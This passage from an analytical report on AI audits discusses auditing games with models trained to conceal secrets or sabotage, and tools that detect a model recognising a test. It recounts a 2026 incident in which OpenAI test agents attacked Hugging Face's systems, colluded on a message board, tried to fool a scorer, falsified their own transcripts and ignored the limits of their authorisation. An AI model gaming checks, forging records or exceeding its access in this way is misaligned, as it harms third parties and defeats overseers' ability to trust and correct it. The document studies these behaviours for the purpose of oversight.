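In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues had already found an advantage for black-box methods. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. When auditors questioned the models directly, two black-box methods, prefilling and user persona sampling, exposed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. In the third setting, where the model hid a single word, no method worked well on direct questions.

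Cywiński and colleagues count a technique as black-box if it only feeds in tokens and samples the ones that follow. That includes writing part of the model's answer or removing the chat format, which many commercial chat services don't let customers do. An outside auditor with an ordinary chat window is closer to the first row of the AuditBench table than to the second, so the best "black-box" results still depend on the developer's cooperation.

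Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Pando* that if an auditor could have learned a behaviour just by questioning the model, a gain from a white-box tool may show only that the auditor questioned it badly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using a known rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule could depend on facts such as how closely anyone was watching. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to cite a false rule based on other facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict the rest.

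When the models explained themselves truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which are related to saliency maps, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which follows a computation from feature to feature) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues explain that gradients track which facts change the decision, whereas the other tools mostly show which facts are in the text, which the auditor can already read.

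They also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I).

Here I is the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions and the explanation. If I is 0.005, even a perfect analyst gains at most 5 percentage points. A truthful explanation makes I small, so internal access is most valuable when the auditor can't trust the model's own account, as when they suspect concealment. Even so, the gains in this experiment were modest.

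### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Most of these experiments came after the best-known argument for giving auditors more access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that serious audits need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

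An auditor can find failures with a finite number of queries but can't rule them out without further assumptions. Black-box results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to find inputs that cause failures, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Data and development records help the auditor trace a problem to its source and see which tests the developer has already run.

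Casper and colleagues also expect interpretability to give assurance that a model lacks a particular fault. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any number of sample conversations. The logic is reasonable, but the test may rarely be useful, because a capable model probably has to represent a user's stated political view to follow the conversation. Representing the view doesn't show that the model panders to it. A classifier could also fail because the information is present in a form it can't detect.

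The part of the argument about interpretability tools has the least support. In AuditBench, these tools did less than well-designed prompting to find concealed behaviour, and none came close to proving that a model had no such behaviour. AuditBench did not test gradient-based searches, further training or access to the training data, so its results don't bear on those parts of the argument. The replay of the game by Marks and colleagues supports the claim about data, and *Pando* gives some support to the claim about gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found black-box access insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

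Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should have more access when people want more scrutiny, and that every audit should disclose the access it had. The second recommendation is easy to accept whatever one thinks of interpretability, because a clean result means little to a reader who doesn't know what the auditors could see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about how the actual system behaves, and asks when auditors need more. One such case is when a model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

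### Models that recognise a test

Developers rely heavily on a model's behaviour when they audit it before release. For Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Anthropic used an automated tester that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Some of the behaviours it found appear in the system card, the developer's description of a new model and its tests. An agent with interpretability tools also found notable behaviours in this audit.

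In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's release audit that relied only on the models' behaviour. A human auditor with an automated assistant had two hours to examine five models, and correctly identified the three that would sabotage the company's work and the two that would not. The assistant's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but its averages and summaries did not show this. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, so passing this audit would be evidence only that a model avoids open sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can recognise artificial conversations might behave well during the audit and misbehave afterwards.

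Testers can look for such recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool that can pick up some of these unspoken signs. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. If h is the activation at layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in h affects the final layer's activation, and average this over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

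J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

They then compute

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where W is the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens leaves out J, so it works badly in early layers, where the model represents things differently. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the use of that concept in one particular sentence.

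In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" although the model had not written that it was in a test. When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, some models showed malicious tendencies that had been hidden. This is probably the best argument here for internal access, because an auditor who saw only the original behaviour would have passed those models. The intervention is stronger evidence than the list of words, for the same reason that swapping letters on an X-ray was stronger evidence than a saliency map.

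An intervention can also mislead, because it puts the model in a state that may never occur in normal use. Auditors need a control, such as removing unrelated directions of the same size, to check whether any similar damage would make the model behave badly. They can also try to make the test more realistic, which doesn't require access to the weights and might bring out the same behaviour.

The lens also gave useful clues about planted faults. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These words suggest intent, but an auditor who saw "trick" in an ordinary model would still have to find out what it referred to. The basic method handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

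According to Anthropic, a language model does most things, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, without the representations that the lens captures. When researchers prevented Claude from using those representations, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. A harmful habit that is as automatic as grammar might therefore never appear in the lens, so the absence of suspicious words is weak evidence that a model is safe.

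### Planted objectives and ordinary ones

The main objection to auditing games is that planted objectives may be easier to find than real ones, because researchers plant them with brief extra training, whereas a real one would emerge from the long and varied training that produces the whole model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) showing that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Cywiński and colleagues saw the effect in an early version of their experiment, where they trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret and the white-box methods looked unrealistically good. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, prefilling and persona sampling did better.

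AuditBench also shows that detection depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of behaviours in models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in models trained on demonstrations with the stricter concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has acquired a bad objective without anyone planting it. Such an objective could be easier to find, because ordinary training may not teach the model to deny it.

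*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid the problem by studying oddities that nobody had planted. An AI investigator searched a model's answers for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that picks random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

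The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. This result held for two main target models and for predictors from three model families, and it did not change when a stronger AI system spent a night looking for better settings. The tools often detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but seldom the causal link between them. The ordinary-language descriptions included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

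Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want them to fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also reports that activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains. Its source for this is work by Karvonen and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

The contrast with planted behaviours is suggestive, but the tasks differed as well as the models. Predicting the effect of an edit to a conversation the agent can read is a different task from discovering a behaviour nobody has noticed. Karvonen and colleagues also limited the tools to reading activations, because an agent that could change them might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. This excluded interventions like the one that exposed hidden tendencies in the workspace paper. Editing the prompt is a more direct way to find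 the cause of an oddity someone has already noticed, and a complete investigation cost only one or two dollars. But an auditor can't use that method on a behaviour that has never appeared in a conversation.

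## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: outside investigators and a developer's records

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The agents were language models that use software tools and can work for days without supervision. Nobody had planted this dangerous behaviour, and investigators had to explain it from records. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack. Eight days later, it announced that outside researchers would assess how the models had behaved.

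OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a report on 26 August. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Both reports bear on Tate's avoidance claim, but only indirectly as it applies to OpenAI's products, because the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests.

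### What each side could read

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | The tests, and the training runs behind the models | About 1,300 transcripts from the tests |
| Messages between agents | Everything left on its servers | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board |
| Network and security logs | Yes | No direct access, but they could request data |
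| Period | April to July 2026 | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| The model behind most of the attack | Deactivated after the incident | No access |

The outsiders' set of transcripts started much smaller. OpenAI first gave them about 80, then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

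OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the messages, which is slightly too confident. By the arithmetic used for the jam camera, one untraced message in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the untraced share, so the sample supports only "at least 95%".

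Until Wijk and colleagues had the larger set of transcripts, they were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been, and they didn't know that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They could tell that the first 285 transcripts were incomplete only because the messages were a separate record of the same events. An investigator without such a record might have assumed the 285 transcripts were complete.

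### What the agents were after

The first public explanation was that the agents wanted to steal answers to the test. Drawing on an account by Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for them in datasets and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's August report also says the agents were trying to find solutions.

Based on the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent most of their effort on the message board trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted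 their answers and passed.

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Nobody had time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's transcript could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. The scorer explanation is still more convincing, because many of these agents already had their answers or had concluded that their task was impossible. A log of the datasets they opened would look much the same under either explanation.

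The reasoning is also evidence that the agents knew they were cheating. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and agents commonly carried on after such remarks. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### How they came to cooperate

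About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the result would help others. The investigators could follow this in detail because they could see who wrote each message, who read it and what the reader did next.

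The outside investigators could not investigate why the agents behaved this way, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI examined that itself. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to channels the models were not supposed to use. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

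OpenAI also found that impossible tasks played a large part. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This finding and the one about training are useful to anyone who designs such tests, but both depend on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

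### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the incident. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate.

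OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues partly addressed this by stating at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits.

The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. However, OpenAI gave them transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and twice invited them back when they said the data were incomplete, which a company that only wanted a favourable report could have declined to do.

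The result is fairly strong evidence about one week of behaviour and very little independent evidence about whether the problem is fixed. For example, OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. If 5% of agents did so in the original test, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.05%, or 15 agents in a run of 30,000. An outside team would need access to the models to check whether the drop is real and whether it would hold for agents that influence one another.

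### Records that nobody acted on, and records the agents changed

OpenAI had some of the relevant information before the attack. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents communicating in the same way during a test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how important the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. More access for outsiders would not have helped unless somebody had read the records in time and had the authority to stop the test.

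A second weakness is that the agents tried to edit their own transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the outsiders' dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so, again to fool the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), Wijk and colleagues found places where the recorded command or its output was false. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique. They can't rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to notice, but they argue that if those existed, they would expect to find some of intermediate skill too.

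OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contained false entries, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless its monitors use a different log. Neither report addresses the discrepancy. It matters for an assurance case because a log can support an avoidance claim only if the system it describes can't write to it.

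### Written reasoning as evidence

Most of the findings about motives come from the agents' chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. This operating record is unusual because the model also uses it. Each token becomes part of the input for the next. For each token, the network can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, one per layer. Long, hard tasks need more sequential steps than that, so the model has to do part of the computation through the text, much as a person multiplying two long numbers has to write down the intermediate results.

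But a model can make a short decision within its layers without writing it in the text. It could favour a job applicant because of their name, then write a paragraph about their qualifications. A model may also learn to cheat without mentioning it if developers reward it for passing tests and penalise it for writing about cheating. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

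An experimenter can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions by changing a step in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the next action changes accordingly, the step probably influenced it. The investigators could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they could only compare what the agents wrote with the agents' actions.

That comparison is a good reason to keep using written reasoning. Agents wrote that they would join the attack and then joined it, and they openly described their plans to deceive the scorer. They planned to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR (2025) had already caught models cheating in its own tests by simple monitoring of their written reasoning, and found that the models knew users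 did not want this. No other method in use has given comparable evidence of motive on this scale. The tools that read a model's activations did poorly in the auditing experiments, even on much smaller problems.

OpenAI has drawn the same conclusion and is extending automated monitoring of reasoning to its training runs and tests. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its searches with hindsight, and it gives no rate of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, a test with 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false alarms, and staff would have to tell them from any real one. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't tell within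 30 minutes whether an alarm is real.

The main argument against relying on written reasoning is that the absence of a stated intention is hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI both found little sign that agents wanted to deceive humans. An agent that writes "avoid the secret scanner" gives good evidence that it tried to evade a security check, but one that writes nothing of the kind may have had no such aim, may have left it out, or may have expressed it in a way the search missed. The agents' openness could also be temporary, since it may have depended on an assumption that nobody would grade their reasoning, which later models could drop. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that would have caught the agents in July may therefore catch less of what their successors do.

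The volume of material is another difficulty. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at 2 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years to read. The investigators therefore relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

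Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. As a precaution, a second model from another developer could analyse the same transcripts, but OpenAI would then have to show a competitor's system the reasoning it most wants to protect.

### Access promised since the attack

The news site The Decoder reported shortly after the attack became public that METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Embedded evaluators would avoid one handicap of the July investigators, who arrived after the event and had to learn how the records worked in a few days. Embedding them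 would not settle who picks the questions, who can remove text from the report, or whether evaluators can run experiments on a model after something goes wrong.

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed writing safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that something is safe enough. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a case written only before release would never have covered it. Agents were also already leaving each other messages during training in May. But a case written before training can't use the finished model's behaviour as evidence, so it has to rest on containment, monitoring and a commitment to stop if certain signs appear. The June alert shows why such a commitment should name the signs in advance.

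The White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary, so access still depends on a company's goodwill. An audit law, such as the one Illinois has passed, can require companies to give access. How much that adds depends mainly on whether auditors may choose their own samples and publish findings that the company dislikes.

Most developers disclose much less to the general public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each kind of information they publish. The indicators cover training data, computing power, risks, how people use the model and other matters. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored about 40 on average, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company can also score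 highly by publishing information about an unsafe model.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have reason to limit access, because someone who steals an evaluator's password could obtain an unreleased model or one without safeguards. To reduce this risk, METR (2026) sorts company data into four levels of sensitivity, with published results on the lowest level and hidden written reasoning and access to unreleased models on the third. It also gives each person as few permissions as possible, puts barriers around sensitive information and monitors its systems for signs of attack. Working on the company's premises, as the July investigators did, reduces the risk further because the data stay in the building.

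Trade secrets are harder to protect because the evidence can itself be the secret. Written reasoning may reveal how a company trains its models, and a competitor with enough of it could use it to train its own models. OpenAI let the investigators read all the reasoning in their transcripts but publish only thirty passages word for word. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets. This is a reasonable compromise because readers can see which words are the agents' own. But readers still have to trust the investigators' reading of the rest, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

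Privacy mattered less here because the agents were working on test problems. It would matter much more in an investigation of ordinary use, where the logs contain people's medical questions, business plans and quarrels. One way to protect privacy is Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists, in which officials ran the tests and returned only totals. The July investigators did something similar with about 18.8 million entries from OpenAI's servers that were not in their dataset. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the entries to confirm that they didn't look like further messages. In both cases the outsiders depended on the organisation to run the test honestly. An embedded evaluator would depend on it less if they could watch the test run, or repeat it on a random sample of the records under a duty of confidentiality.
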